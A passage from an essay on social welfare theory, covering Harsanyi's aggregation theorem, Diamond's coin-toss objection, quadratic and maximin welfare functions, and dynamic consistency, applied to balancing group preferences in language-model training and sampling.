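It remains to find the two terms on the right. By the definition of utility, person 1 finds the outcome worth u_1 exactly as good as a lottery with probability u_1 of their best outcome and their worst otherwise. If person 2 has the worst outcome in any case, society must be indifferent too, so W(u_1, 0) = u_1 W(1, 0). The same reasoning for person 2 gives

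W(u_1, u_2) = W(1, 0) u_1 + W(0, 1) u_2.

Each person's weight is society's utility for giving that person the best outcome and the other person the worst. The proof assumes that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for the other, an assumption Harsanyi did not state in 1955. More technical proofs avoid this assumption, so the theorem also covers the siblings example, where no response is worth (1, 1) or (0, 0).

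Each version of maximin violates a different premise. When u_1 = u_2 = 1, ex post maximin gives the first coin toss a value of 0.5 and the second a value of 0, although each person has the same prospects in both. This violates the Pareto principle. Ex ante maximin gives both coin tosses the same value, 0.5, as the principle requires. But it gives the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) a value of 0 each, so it values the second coin toss above the average value of its two outcomes, which expected utility theory does not allow.

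### Diamond's case

In Diamond's example, a government has one unit of an indivisible good (a kidney in Segal's *Randomization and Fairness*) and two identical people, Ann and Bob, who both want it. The government can give the good to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. The expected utilities add up to 1 either way, so a society that ranks options by this sum has no reason to toss the coin.

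The indifference follows from the independence axiom even without the theorem. The two people are alike, so society is indifferent between Ann having the good and Bob having it. In the coin toss, Ann gets the good on heads and Bob gets it on tails. Giving it to Ann on tails as well replaces one outcome with another that is equally good, so by independence the lottery is as good as before. But Ann now gets the good whichever way the coin lands, so giving it to her for certain is exactly as good as tossing the coin.

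Diamond found this unacceptable because the coin toss gives Bob a "fair shake", and giving the good to Ann outright does not. Anyone who agrees must reject the independence axiom as a condition on society's preferences, because the other assumptions in the derivation are compatible with preferring the coin. That preference does not depend on favouring either person, so Ann and Bob can still have equal claims. Both can satisfy expected utility theory, since each wants the higher chance of getting the good. The Pareto principle does not rank the two options, because Ann does better with certainty and Bob with the coin.

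Mongin and Pivato point out that the preference also conflicts with a weaker principle, statewise dominance. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the good under both policies. If it lands tails, the certain policy gives the good to Ann and the coin toss gives it to Bob, which society regards as equally good. The coin toss is therefore no better than certainty however the coin lands, yet Diamond prefers it. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice, but the dispute is about whether independence is one of those standards.

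The economist Amartya Sen observed that the example is compelling only if we can compare how well off Ann and Bob are. If Bob would be much better off than Ann even without the good, few people would think fairness required a coin toss.

The same structure appears in the choice between always giving the verdict a = (1, 0) and tossing a coin between a and the balanced answer b = (0, 1). Ex ante maximin favours the coin toss, so a developer who trains a model with the MaxMin-RLHF objective sides with Diamond.

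### A theorem for those who prefer the coin

Without independence, Harsanyi's remaining premises allow a great many welfare functions. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) keeps those premises and replaces independence with two conditions.

They call the weaker of these mixture symmetry. If two options a and b are equally good, then a lottery that gives a with probability α and b with probability 1 − α is as good as the lottery with the probabilities reversed. Independence implies the stronger condition that every mixture of a and b is equally good. Segal justifies mixture symmetry by arguing that when a biased coin decides between two equally good options, it should not matter which option goes with which side.

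Randomisation preference is a condition that captures the concern for fair chances. Under it, if society is indifferent between two options, but someone prefers the first and someone else prefers the second, an even lottery over them is strictly better than either. The condition does not apply when nobody has a stake in the choice, because then there are no competing claims to reconcile.

Epstein and Segal prove that society meets all these conditions if and only if its preferences correspond to a welfare function of expected utilities that has three properties. It contains no terms beyond squares and products of two utilities, it rises with every person's utility, and it is strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means that halfway between two different, equally good points there is always a better one. The simplest example for two people is

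W = u_1 + u_2 + u_1 u_2.

If Ann gets the good for certain, W = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the value is the same if Bob gets it. With the coin toss, each has an expected utility of one half, so

W = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25.

If Ann's chance is p, then W = 1 + p(1 − p). This is the same for p and 1 − p, as mixture symmetry requires, and is highest at p = 1/2. A lottery that gives Ann a 90 per cent chance scores 1.09, so even a small chance for Bob raises W. Only the order of the scores matters, because any increasing transformation of W ranks the options the same way.

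It is easy to see why quadratic functions satisfy mixture symmetry. For two sets of expected utilities u and v, multiplying out gives

W(αu + (1 − α)v) − W((1 − α)u + αv) = (2α − 1)(W(u) − W(v)),

which is zero whenever u and v are equally good. The proof that only quadratic functions will do is much harder. Epstein and Segal derive it from earlier work by Chew and themselves on individual choice under risk.

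If we treat group rewards as utilities for the moment, the compromise response c = (0.4, 0.4) gets a W of 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96. This is less than the 1 for always giving a. A society can therefore prefer fair chances and still rank an answer that does nothing for group 2 above a compromise. The preference for c over a depends on how strongly the welfare function penalises inequality. Epstein and Segal illustrate this with a symmetric family that, for two people, has the form

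W = λ(u_1² + u_2²) + 2u_1 u_2, with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 1 this is the square of the sum, which ranks options as the sum does. Smaller values of λ penalise differences between the two utilities more heavily. The score is λ for always giving a, (1 + λ)/2 for the coin toss and 0.32(1 + λ) for the compromise. The compromise scores higher than always giving a when λ is below about 0.47. The coin toss scores higher than the compromise at every λ, because it gives both groups a higher expected reward and the welfare function respects the Pareto principle.

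For the symmetric family, Epstein and Segal assume a common scale with a meaningful zero, so that statements like "twice as well off" make sense. Learned rewards lack such a zero, so any particular value of λ is hard to interpret when the family is applied to them.

### Ex ante maximin as a limiting case

Ex ante maximin, like the quadratic function, ranks the coin higher, but it is not quadratic. Epstein and Segal remark that any strictly quasi-concave function of expected utilities can express a concern for fair chances, and that they use only quadratic ones mainly because they find mixture symmetry appealing.

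Dütting and colleagues use a family of welfare functions that runs through this class, from the average at α = 0 to the minimum as α goes to infinity. Applied to expected rewards, these functions give the coin toss a value of 0.5 at every α. The value of always giving answer a falls from 0.5 at α = 0 to 0.25 at α = 1/2, and is 0 from α = 1 onwards. At every finite α above zero, the function is strictly quasi-concave on positive rewards. Ex ante maximin is the limit of the family, and therefore the extreme case of a concern for fair chances.

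Several of Epstein and Segal's conditions fail at this limit. The table compares four rules for combining group rewards.

| Rule | Pareto principle | Independence | Mixture symmetry | Randomisation preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, positive weights | yes | yes | yes | no |
| u_1 + u_2 + u_1 u_2 (expected) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ex ante maximin | only if every group gains | no | no | with two groups |
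| Ex post maximin | no | yes | yes | no |

Ex ante maximin satisfies only the weaker form of the Pareto principle. If every group expects to do better, the minimum rises. But (0.5, 1) is no better than (0.5, 0.5) by this rule, even though group 2 gains and nobody loses.

Mixture symmetry fails for responses such as y = (0.2, 0.4) and z = (1, 0.2), which both have a minimum of 0.2. Giving y with probability 0.75 and z otherwise yields expected rewards of (0.4, 0.35). Reversing the probabilities yields (0.8, 0.25), which has a lower minimum. Someone who applies ex ante maximin will therefore care which response gets the higher probability, because the two responses favor different groups.

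With three groups, ex ante maximin may no longer favour randomising. If one response is worth (1, 0, 0) and another (0, 1, 0), an even lottery gives expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5, 0). The minimum is still zero, so ex ante maximin ranks the lottery no higher than either response, even though the lottery gives groups 1 and 2 fairer chances. Diamond's objection to the sum therefore also applies to ex ante maximin whenever a third group gets the lowest reward under both responses. A common repair is to break ties by comparing the rewards of the second-worst-off group.

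Diamond's example shows that society should sometimes prefer a lottery, but it does not establish how much weight the worst-off group should have. The quadratic function and ex ante maximin both favor the lottery between Ann and Bob, but they rank many other options differently. A developer who finds Diamond persuasive still needs a separate argument for maximin.

### Fairness that depends on the other side of the coin

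Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that even much weaker notions of fairness than Diamond's conflict with independence. They consider one person's preferences about money for "me" and "you", using only fair coin tosses. Suppose I weakly prefer (8, 5), with my share written first, to the more equal (7, 7). Now suppose a coin toss gives one of these on tails and (1000, 0) on heads. Since heads would be so unfair to you, I might now prefer to have (7, 7) on tails. Fudenberg and Levine's condition requires only one such reversal. Independence rules it out, because it requires my preference between the two to stay the same when both are combined with the same outcome on heads.

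Ex ante maximin produces reversals of this kind. As a single response, d = (0.6, 0.5) is better than e = (0.3, 0.9) because its minimum is higher, 0.5 against 0.3. If each is mixed evenly with the verdict a = (1, 0), the expected rewards are (0.8, 0.25) with d and (0.65, 0.45) with e, so the mixture with e is better. The value of giving d therefore depends on how often the model might have given a instead. An annotator, who judges answers one at a time, cannot tell whether d or e is the right response to add to the policy.

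Fudenberg and Levine apply their result to five well-known models of social preferences from experimental economics, all specified for outcomes without risk. One of these models, by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, combines a person's own income, the total income, and the lower of the two incomes. There are two obvious ways to extend such a model to lotteries. Taking the expected value of the whole function satisfies independence but eliminates any concern for fair chances. Replacing each person's income with its expected value preserves that concern but violates independence. Fudenberg and Levine mention min(E[m], E[y]), the lower of the two expected incomes, as an obvious violation. Ex ante maximin maximises this quantity.

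Their impossibility theorem concerns ex post fairness, which they define as a preference, in at least one case, for two people to do well or badly together. An example is preferring a coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) to one between (1, 0) and (0, 1). They prove that no transitive preferences can combine this with the following two conditions:

- My ranking of lotteries over my own outcomes does not depend on which of your outcomes they coincide with.
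- It makes no difference which outcome goes with heads and which with tails.

To prove this, suppose I prefer the coin toss that gives (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails to the one that gives (0, 1) on heads and (1, 0) on tails. In both, you get 1 on heads and 0 on tails. By the first condition, my preference should stay the same if your two outcomes are swapped, so I must prefer (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails to (0, 0) on heads and (1, 1) on tails. But these are the original two coin tosses with heads and tails swapped, and my preference between them has reversed, which contradicts the second condition.

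A welfare function that depends only on each group's expected reward therefore cannot favor policies under which the groups do well or badly together. Ex ante maximin gives both coin tosses a score of 0.5, although one satisfies both groups or neither and the other always satisfies exactly one. Fudenberg and Levine construct preferences that are fair in both senses by mixing the two ways of extending a model to lotteries, but these preferences satisfy neither independence nor the first condition above.

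### Do learned rewards measure welfare under a lottery?

The argument so far treats group rewards as utilities. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about the goals a future AI should have, applies the theorem directly by putting an AI in the place of society. It concludes that the AI should maximise the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utility functions. This is difficult to apply to a language model because developers do not have these utility functions.

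Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that its premises contradict each other if people have different probabilities as well as different utilities. Language models fit this assumption well because a model's policy assigns an explicit probability to each response, and everyone can use those probabilities, even if few users ever see them.

The utilities are a greater problem. Harsanyi derives utilities from choices among lotteries, whereas annotators normally choose between two responses they can read in full. Such choices don't show whether someone would risk a useless answer for the chance of an excellent one.

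Suppose each group values a response with reward r at √r. Each group's favourite response is still worth 1 to it and its least favourite 0, but the compromise is now worth √0.4, or about 0.63, to each group. The coin toss between a and b is still worth 0.5. Both groups therefore prefer the certain compromise to the coin toss, so it ranks higher under the Pareto principle and under ex ante maximin applied to these utilities. It also has the higher sum of utilities, 1.26 to 1. Using utilities instead of rewards removes the conflict between the two orders of averaging.

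If only group 1 is averse to risk in this way, the compromise c is worth 0.63 to group 1 and 0.4 to group 2. Ex ante maximin then gives c about 81 per cent of the time and b otherwise, which is worth about 0.51 to each group. The same rankings of responses are therefore consistent with all three policies in these examples: an even coin toss, the compromise with certainty, and an uneven mixture.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for such problems. Data are sufficient for a task only if all reward functions that would generate those data lead to the same result. The functions r and √r rank all single responses identically, but ex ante maximin selects the coin toss under r and the compromise under √r. Error-free rankings therefore fail the test, however many a developer collects.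 *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, under the standard model of preferences, there are also tasks with several steps in which error-free comparisons never suffice to recover the best policies.

When annotators are inconsistent, the Bradley–Terry formula can distinguish r from √r, but it does so from how consistently they choose, which is different from their attitude to risk. If two annotators both choose a over c nine times in ten, the formula assigns them the same reward difference between a and c, even though only one of them may be willing to give up c for an even chance of a or b.

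Expected learned reward measures a group's welfare under a lottery only if two assumptions hold. The rewards must measure how good each response is for the group, so that a step from 0 to 0.4 is really two thirds as large an improvement as a step from 0.4 to 1. The group must also be risk-neutral about how good the response is for it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call a general form of the second assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that a gamble with even chances of doubling someone's well-being or reducing it to zero is as good for that person as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight, though they sketch an indirect argument for it.

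Diamond's case does not depend on either assumption. It involves only the best and worst outcomes, so changing the values in between leaves certainty at (1, 0) and the coin toss at (0.5, 0.5). The objection to always giving answer a therefore carries over to language models more securely than the preference for a coin toss over a compromise, which depends entirely on how much the groups value the middling answer.

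Developers could measure the utility of the compromise c by asking an annotator from group 1 to choose between c for certain and a lottery that gives a with probability s and b otherwise. The value of s at which the annotator is indifferent is the utility of c on a scale from b to a. If the utility of c is above one half for both groups, everyone prefers the compromise to the coin toss. This method assumes that annotators satisfy expected utility theory, and Epstein and Segal note that research on actual choices casts doubt on this assumption.

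It would also leave open an objection that Sen raised against Harsanyi. Someone's utility for c may be 0.63 because c is nearly as good for them as a, or because they dislike gambling. Mongin and Pivato explain that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not separate these possibilities, so treating the number as a measure of welfare requires a further assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this assumption affects how distributions are ranked. If utility is the square root of well-being, adding up utilities favours giving two people 5 units of well-being each over giving one of them 10 and the other none, while adding up well-being ranks the two equally. A developer who learned utilities from lotteries and maximised their sum could therefore give priority to the worse-off group without having chosen an egalitarian welfare function.

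## Whether a preference for lotteries is consistent

Anyone who agrees with Diamond that the government should toss a coin has a problem once the coin lands. Suppose Ann wins. The government can now give her the good or toss again, and it has already ranked a toss above giving her the good outright. If it ignores the result and tosses again, the same reasoning applies to the next result, and nobody ever gets the good.

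### The second toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers to decide by tossing a coin. Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and he asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. The risk that Benjamin bore still counts in her decision, even though it is over.

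The overall probabilities support her. Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that a second toss for the loser's benefit turns even chances into three quarters and one quarter. Under the quadratic welfare function u_1 + u_2 + u_1 u_2, that plan scores 1.19, compared with 1.25 for accepting the result of the first toss.

This answers Benjamin, but the mother would also keep the chances even if she tossed again whichever child won. If she would have tossed again after a win for Benjamin, she ought to toss again after a win for Abigail, since otherwise Abigail's overall chance is three quarters. Tossing again either way is no fairer than obeying the first toss, though, and it takes longer. The mother should therefore decide before she tosses what she will do after each result, and then do it.

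Epstein and Segal build this reply into the welfare function. After a draw, society ranks the remaining options by their effect on everyone's overall chances, including the chances on the side of the coin that did not come up. Suppose Ann has won, and Bob would have had the good on tails. If the remaining options give the two of them expected utilities u_1 and u_2, their overall expected utilities are u_1/2 and (u_2 + 1)/2. Putting these into the quadratic function and dropping constants gives

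W* = 3u_1 + 2u_2 + u_1 u_2.

Giving Ann the good now scores 3, tossing the coin again scores 2.75, and giving Bob the good scores 2. Their weights were equal before the first toss, but Bob's weight is lower afterwards because he would have benefited from tails.

Epstein and Segal also give an example in which starting afresh leaves everyone with worse prospects. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to its owner, and two units are worth 3. Society maximises the product of the two expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of ½ × 12 + ½ × 2 = 7. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. If society then ignores the toss and maximises the product afresh, it gives all the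 money to the loser, because 10 × 3 = 30. If it always does this, each person's expected utility before the toss is only ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5.

### What the objection assumes

The argument for a second toss relies on what decision theorists call consequentialism, the principle that a choice at any moment should depend only on what can still happen. Machina answers that this principle is essentially the independence axiom applied over time, a reply that Gul and Lantto (1990) quote in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* and find "quite compelling". Someone who rejects independence has no reason to accept consequentialism, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

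That shows the objection is not a refutation, but it does not explain why past risks should matter. In a private gamble, a chance that came to nothing seems irrelevant afterwards. Fairness gives a reason to count it, because the toss was a way of meeting Benjamin's claim. Epstein and Segal therefore think the case for counting past risks is much stronger for social preferences than for individual ones. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that if people value certain prospects for their own sake, their resulting choices over time cannot show that they are irrational.

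Decision theorists distinguish three ways of acting when later preferences conflict with an earlier plan. A myopic planner does whatever looks best at each moment. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices and picks a plan it will carry out. A resolute planner sticks to the original plan. The mother is resolute. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) argue that resolute choice makes a concern for fair procedures consistent over time, without any device that binds the planner in advance.

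Bradley and Stefánsson test resoluteness on a harder case. A planner can give a good to one person outright or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it. If the planner tosses the coin, the winner suffers a small loss. The planner still prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. But once the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person would avoid the loss, and the toss may no longer seem to offer any benefit. A sophisticated planner would foresee this and never toss the coin.

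They answer that having a chance is a benefit in itself, and that the planner destroys this benefit by ignoring the result of the lottery. This is plausible, since a draw that the planner was always going to set aside gave nobody a real chance. But it means the planner must knowingly choose an outcome that is worse in total than another one still available.

### Harsanyi's natural lottery

In 1975 Harsanyi attacked the idea that artificial lotteries make decisions fairer. Segal summarises two of his arguments. The first is that a lottery does not make the allocation equal, because one person still gets the good and the other gets nothing. The second is that a lottery does not relieve the planner of a hard choice, because nobody has to follow its result.

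The second point is strongest when the planner tosses the coin in private. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because no other method guards against partiality. Drawing lots guards against it only if people can see the draw and check that those in charge follow the result.

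Harsanyi also argued that artificial lotteries are unnecessary because chance already distributes people's genes. If random allocation is fairer, society should apparently use genetic engineering to shuffle those genes. Hardly anyone would think this better than leaving them alone, and Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery".

Epstein and Segal give the same reply that the mother gives Benjamin. Before birth, everyone would have an equal claim to the best genes, so a random allocation is desirable, and nature provides one. After birth, the draw is over and the claims are no longer equal, so a second draw would add nothing and may make matters worse.

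They also use the argument against Harsanyi. Suppose surgeons could transplant organs without risk or cost. When someone's organ fails, society could let that person bear the loss, or it could pick someone at random and force the two to swap organs. A society that adds up utilities is indifferent between these policies, since one person lacks a working organ either way. A society that takes account of the natural draw prefers to leave the organs where they are, which is surely what most people would want.

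This reply depends on how far back one starts counting chances. Suppose a country must send one of two people to war, and they differ only in eye colour. Viewed from before their birth, a rule that always drafts the green-eyed person is a fair lottery. Epstein and Segal say that an artificial draw is better than this rule only if society is still indifferent about which of the two to draft, and their model does not determine whether it is. A developer could defend always giving the verdict a in the same way, by arguing that accidents of birth and upbringing determined which users came to want verdicts. Anyone who rejects that defence but accepts the reply about genes needs a separate account of which past chances count.

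### Putting the draw into the outcome

Another way to defend the coin toss is to keep the independence axiom and describe the outcomes in more detail. John Broome suggested treating fairness as part of the outcome. If "Ann receives the good after a fair draw" is worth 1.1 and "Ann receives the good without a draw" is worth 1, and likewise for Bob, then the coin toss has an expected value of 1.1, while giving Ann the good outright has a value of 1. Society can then prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility.

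This blocks the derivation that made the toss and the certain gift equally good. The derivation replaced Bob's win on tails with a win for Ann. Under the finer descriptions, it must replace "Bob receives the good after a fair draw" with "Ann receives the good after a fair draw". But if Ann wins on both heads and tails, there was no fair draw. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, reports that Broome himself saw the problem that an outcome's unfairness may depend on what would have happened otherwise. Harsanyi's theorem requires society to rank every lottery over the outcomes, and some of these lotteries now contradict the descriptions of their outcomes.

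Karni avoids the contradiction by treating the procedure as part of the social state. Giving the good to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a fair coin are then three different social states, and the independence axiom applies only to lotteries that select among them. A hidden draw that picks either "give it to Ann" or "give it to Bob" gives Ann and Bob the same chances as an open coin toss, but society can rank it lower.

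In Karni's version of the story, the mother has one ticket to Disney World. She can toss the coin in another room and announce the result, or toss it in front of the children. Most language models resemble the first case, since users see the answer but not the draw. If Karni is right that a procedure's fairness depends on people knowing which procedure was used, sampling an answer in secret may not be fair in that sense.

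Karni's welfare function is a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but a person's utility from a procedure need not be proportional to their chance of getting the good. In the paper's example, a procedure that gives the good to Ann with probability p and otherwise to Bob is worth √p to her and √(1 − p) to him. The sum is 1 if either person is certain to get the good and about 1.41 if a fair coin decides.

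Since the utilities describe whole procedures, they can also reflect concern for how a procedure treats others. Suppose three patients need one kidney, and two procedures give them chances of (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The first patient has the same chance in both. Epstein and Segal's theory implies that this patient is indifferent, while Karni's allows a preference for the second procedure because it is fairer to the other two. An experiment could test which theory describes people better.

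Both proposals keep independence, but it excludes little. In Karni's framework, the utilities could instead be p² and (1 − p)². The fair coin would then have the lowest sum of any procedure, 0.5, and the axiom would still be satisfied. If outcomes can be described in any way, the axiom excludes even less. A mother who prefers coin tosses only on Tuesdays satisfies it if "received after a toss on a Tuesday" counts as a separate outcome.

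A defender can reply that a difference between outcomes should count only if it is reasonable to care about it. Whether a draw was fair would then count, but whether it took place on a Tuesday would not. The axiom was supposed to settle whether a preference for lotteries is consistent, but on this reply the answer depends on a judgement about what is reasonable to care about, and Harsanyi and Diamond disagreed about that.

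### What half a chance is worth to each person

Anyone who agrees with Diamond must give up statewise dominance for society. Giving it up doesn't settle how individuals value chances, which affects whether the toss is an improvement.

Suppose $100 can go to Ann, to Bob or to the winner of a coin toss, and Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk. Let c be the certain sum that each finds as good as an even chance of $100. Let e be the sum for which society finds giving e to both as good as giving $100 to one and nothing to the other. Since each person finds the toss as good as c, the Pareto principle implies that the toss is as good for society as giving c to both. Society therefore prefers the toss to giving one person the money exactly when c is greater than e, which means that society is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk.

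This condition can fail even in a society that cares about fair chances. Rank-dependent utility theory, a rival to expected utility theory, allows cautious people to give an even chance less than half the weight of certainty. If a chance p of a good is worth p² times the good itself, an even chance is worth only a quarter of the good. The quadratic function then gives the toss 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 ≈ 0.56, compared with 1 for giving the good to Ann. The gain in fairness is too small to offset the harm the risk does to both people. Society also cannot explain a preference for the toss by adopting rank-dependent theory itself, because that theory satisfies statewise dominance.

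Bradley and Stefánsson suggest instead that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. They think the same attitude explains why many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. If a chance p is worth √p, a coin toss between two people has a total value of about 1.41, compared with 1 for giving the good to one of them outright. Adding up these values therefore favors the toss without any special concern for equality.

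This explanation has an awkward consequence when people value chances differently. Suppose a chance p is worth √p to Ann and p to Bob. If Ann gets p and Bob gets the rest, the sum √p + (1 − p) is highest when Ann's chance is one quarter. She gets the smaller chance because a small chance already gives her much of the benefit.

Such attitudes to chances can also change which policy is best for groups of users. If both groups gave an even chance a weight of 0.25, a coin toss between the verdict a and the balanced answer b would be worth 0.25 to each group, less than the compromise c, which is worth 0.4. If the weight were 0.7, the toss would be worth 0.7 to each group, more than a compromise worth 0.6.

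### Re-planning in the middle of an answer

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and a conversation may last many turns, so the model has opportunities to draw again, as Benjamin asked his mother to do. An ex ante maximin planner that recalculates its best policy midway may abandon the side that the first draw selected.

Suppose the sibling conversation has two turns. In the first, the model opens with either a verdict or a balanced account. In the second, it can continue in the same way or switch to a compromise. Continuing gives the whole conversation a reward of (1, 0) after a verdict and (0, 1) after a balanced opening. Switching gives (0.3, 0.3) in either case. A compromise planned from the start gives (0.4, 0.4), because it is more coherent than one added halfway.

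At the start, the best plan is to toss a coin for the opening and follow through, which gives each group an expected reward of 0.5. Suppose the coin selects the verdict. A planner that now ignores the coin toss compares continuing, which gives (1, 0) and a minimum of 0, with switching, which gives (0.3, 0.3) and a minimum of 0.3, so it switches. Randomizing between the two would not help, because any chance of continuing lowers group 2's expected reward. The planner also switches after a balanced opening, for the same reason.

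| Planner | What it does | Expected rewards | Lowest realised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | tosses for the opening, then continues | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Sophisticated | compromises from the start | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Myopic | tosses for the opening, then switches | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 |

Following through is best by the ex ante standard, and compromising from the start is best by the ex post standard. The myopic planner does worse than the sophisticated planner by both standards. A developer who cannot prevent re-planning should therefore not start with the toss.

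A planner that maximises the sum has no such problem. Write s for the opening and P(s) for its probability. The expected total is

Σ_g E[r_g] = Σ_s P(s) Σ_g E[r_g | s],

so choosing the continuation with the highest expected total after each opening also gives the highest total overall. In the example, continuing is worth 1 and switching 0.6, and the planner continues. The ex ante maximin objective is

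min over g of Σ_s P(s) E[r_g | s].

The minimum is taken after averaging over openings, so the best way to continue after opening with a verdict depends on what the model would have done after a balanced opening.

The zero-sum game used to derive ex ante maximin explains the difference. The imaginary opponent chooses one set of weights on the groups for the whole conversation, but a planner that starts afresh lets the opponent choose again after seeing the opening. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, explain that consequentialism and dynamic consistency together allow a planner to solve a problem step by step. In models that maximise a minimum over possible probabilities, this is made possible by a condition called rectangularity, which ensures, roughly, that letting the opponent choose again changes nothing.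 A fixed list of groups fails this condition whenever different openings leave different groups worst off.

A simple remedy is to keep the original weights. With half the weight on each group, continuing after a verdict is worth 0.5 and switching is worth 0.3, so the planner continues. If it recalculates the weights after the verdict, it puts all the weight on group 2 and switches. The fixed weights make the two openings equally good, so the planner still needs the coin to choose between them with the right probabilities.

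Ordinary sampling does not re-plan, because the software draws each word from probabilities that training has already fixed. The product of these probabilities is the policy's probability for the whole response. Re-planning becomes a risk when software searches for the best continuation during a conversation, or when a developer applies ex ante maximin separately at each turn during training, which would teach the model to switch.

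### The regenerate button

Many chat programs have a button that makes the model answer the same prompt again. If the policy is a lottery, every user can use the button to get the second toss that the mother refused Benjamin. Under an even lottery between a and b, the chance of seeing one's preferred answer at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1/2)^n, which is 3/4 for two draws and 7/8 for three.

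The mother's reason for refusing does not apply when each user asks for their own answer. There was only one treat, so a second chance for Benjamin could have taken it from Abigail. A user from group 1 who draws again takes nothing from anyone in group 2. If members of both groups draw three times and keep the best answer, each has an expected reward of 0.875, whereas a model that always gives the compromise provides 0.4 however many times they draw.

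Drawing again takes time, but the lottery can still be worthwhile. If each extra draw reduces a user's reward by k, and the user continues until the preferred answer appears, the user makes one extra draw on average and has an expected net reward of 1 − k. Continuing is worthwhile as long as k is less than 1/2, and the lottery then gives each group more than 0.5 in expectation.

These gains require users to know that another draw may give a different kind of answer and to recognise the better one. Recognising it is easy for a user who simply prefers verdicts, but harder for one who wants medical advice. Repeated draws also expose users to more bad answers. Under the even lottery, the chance of seeing at least one answer worth 0 rises at the same rate, from 1/2 with one draw to 3/4 with two and 7/8 with three. This matters little if the user can ignore the bad answer, but a great deal if reading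 it does harm.

The button also favours those who use it. If members of group 1 always draw twice and members of group 2 only once, the even lottery gives them expected rewards of 0.75 and 0.5. The developer would have to reduce the probability of a to about 0.38 to maximise the lower reward, which would give each group about 0.62. Group 1 would then have worse odds on every draw because its members are persistent. If the developer instead ignores the button and keeps the lottery that is fair for a single draw, the more persistent group does better.

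The button raises the mother's problem again when both groups must live with the same answer. If the two siblings agree to let the model settle their quarrel, and the one holding the phone draws once more after an unwelcome answer, that sibling's chance of a favorable answer rises to 3/4 and the other's falls to 1/4.

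## The case for judging realised outcomes

Defenders of Diamond's coin toss give weight to the loser's chance of winning, while the opposing view counts only what people end up with. Three prospects for two people, Ann and Bob, show how the two views differ. Each involves a fair coin toss, though in the last the outcome is the same however the coin lands.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
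|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Expected utilities are the same in "together" and "opposed", because each person has an even chance of getting 1 in both cases. A criterion based only on inequality in realised outcomes ranks "opposed" and "fixed" equally, because one person gets 1 and the other gets 0 however the coin lands. In *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey credits the comparison to Broome and to Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler. He finds it intuitive that "together" is best and "fixed" worst. Neither form of maximin gives that full order, and the sum gives all three the same score, so anyone who shares the intuition needs a criterion that takes both chances and outcomes into account.

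Ralph Keeney, who studied public risks, noted that many people would rather accept one certain death than an even chance of two. If 0 stands for death, they prefer "opposed" and "fixed" to "together". Fleurbaey suspects that this preference rests on an illusion. Most people would think it fairer for ten people to have a one in ten chance of all gaining $10 than for one of them to gain $10 for certain. The same should hold for losing $10, and an early death is a larger loss of the same kind. But Fleurbaey sees two ways to make sense of the preference. Society might set aside its aversion to inequality when losses are large and try to keep the number of victims small, or it might take into account that a disaster that kills everyone also prevents their descendants from existing.

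### An adviser who knows how the coin will land

The main argument for judging realised outcomes appeals to what a better-informed adviser would recommend. Suppose the adviser knows how the coin will land and ranks final outcomes exactly as the decision-maker does. If the adviser would recommend the same policy whichever way the coin lands, the decision-maker can work out the recommendation without asking, and should follow it now. Fleurbaey (2010) uses this argument in *Assessing risky social situations* to defend statewise dominance, the principle that one policy is better than another if it has a better result in every possible case.

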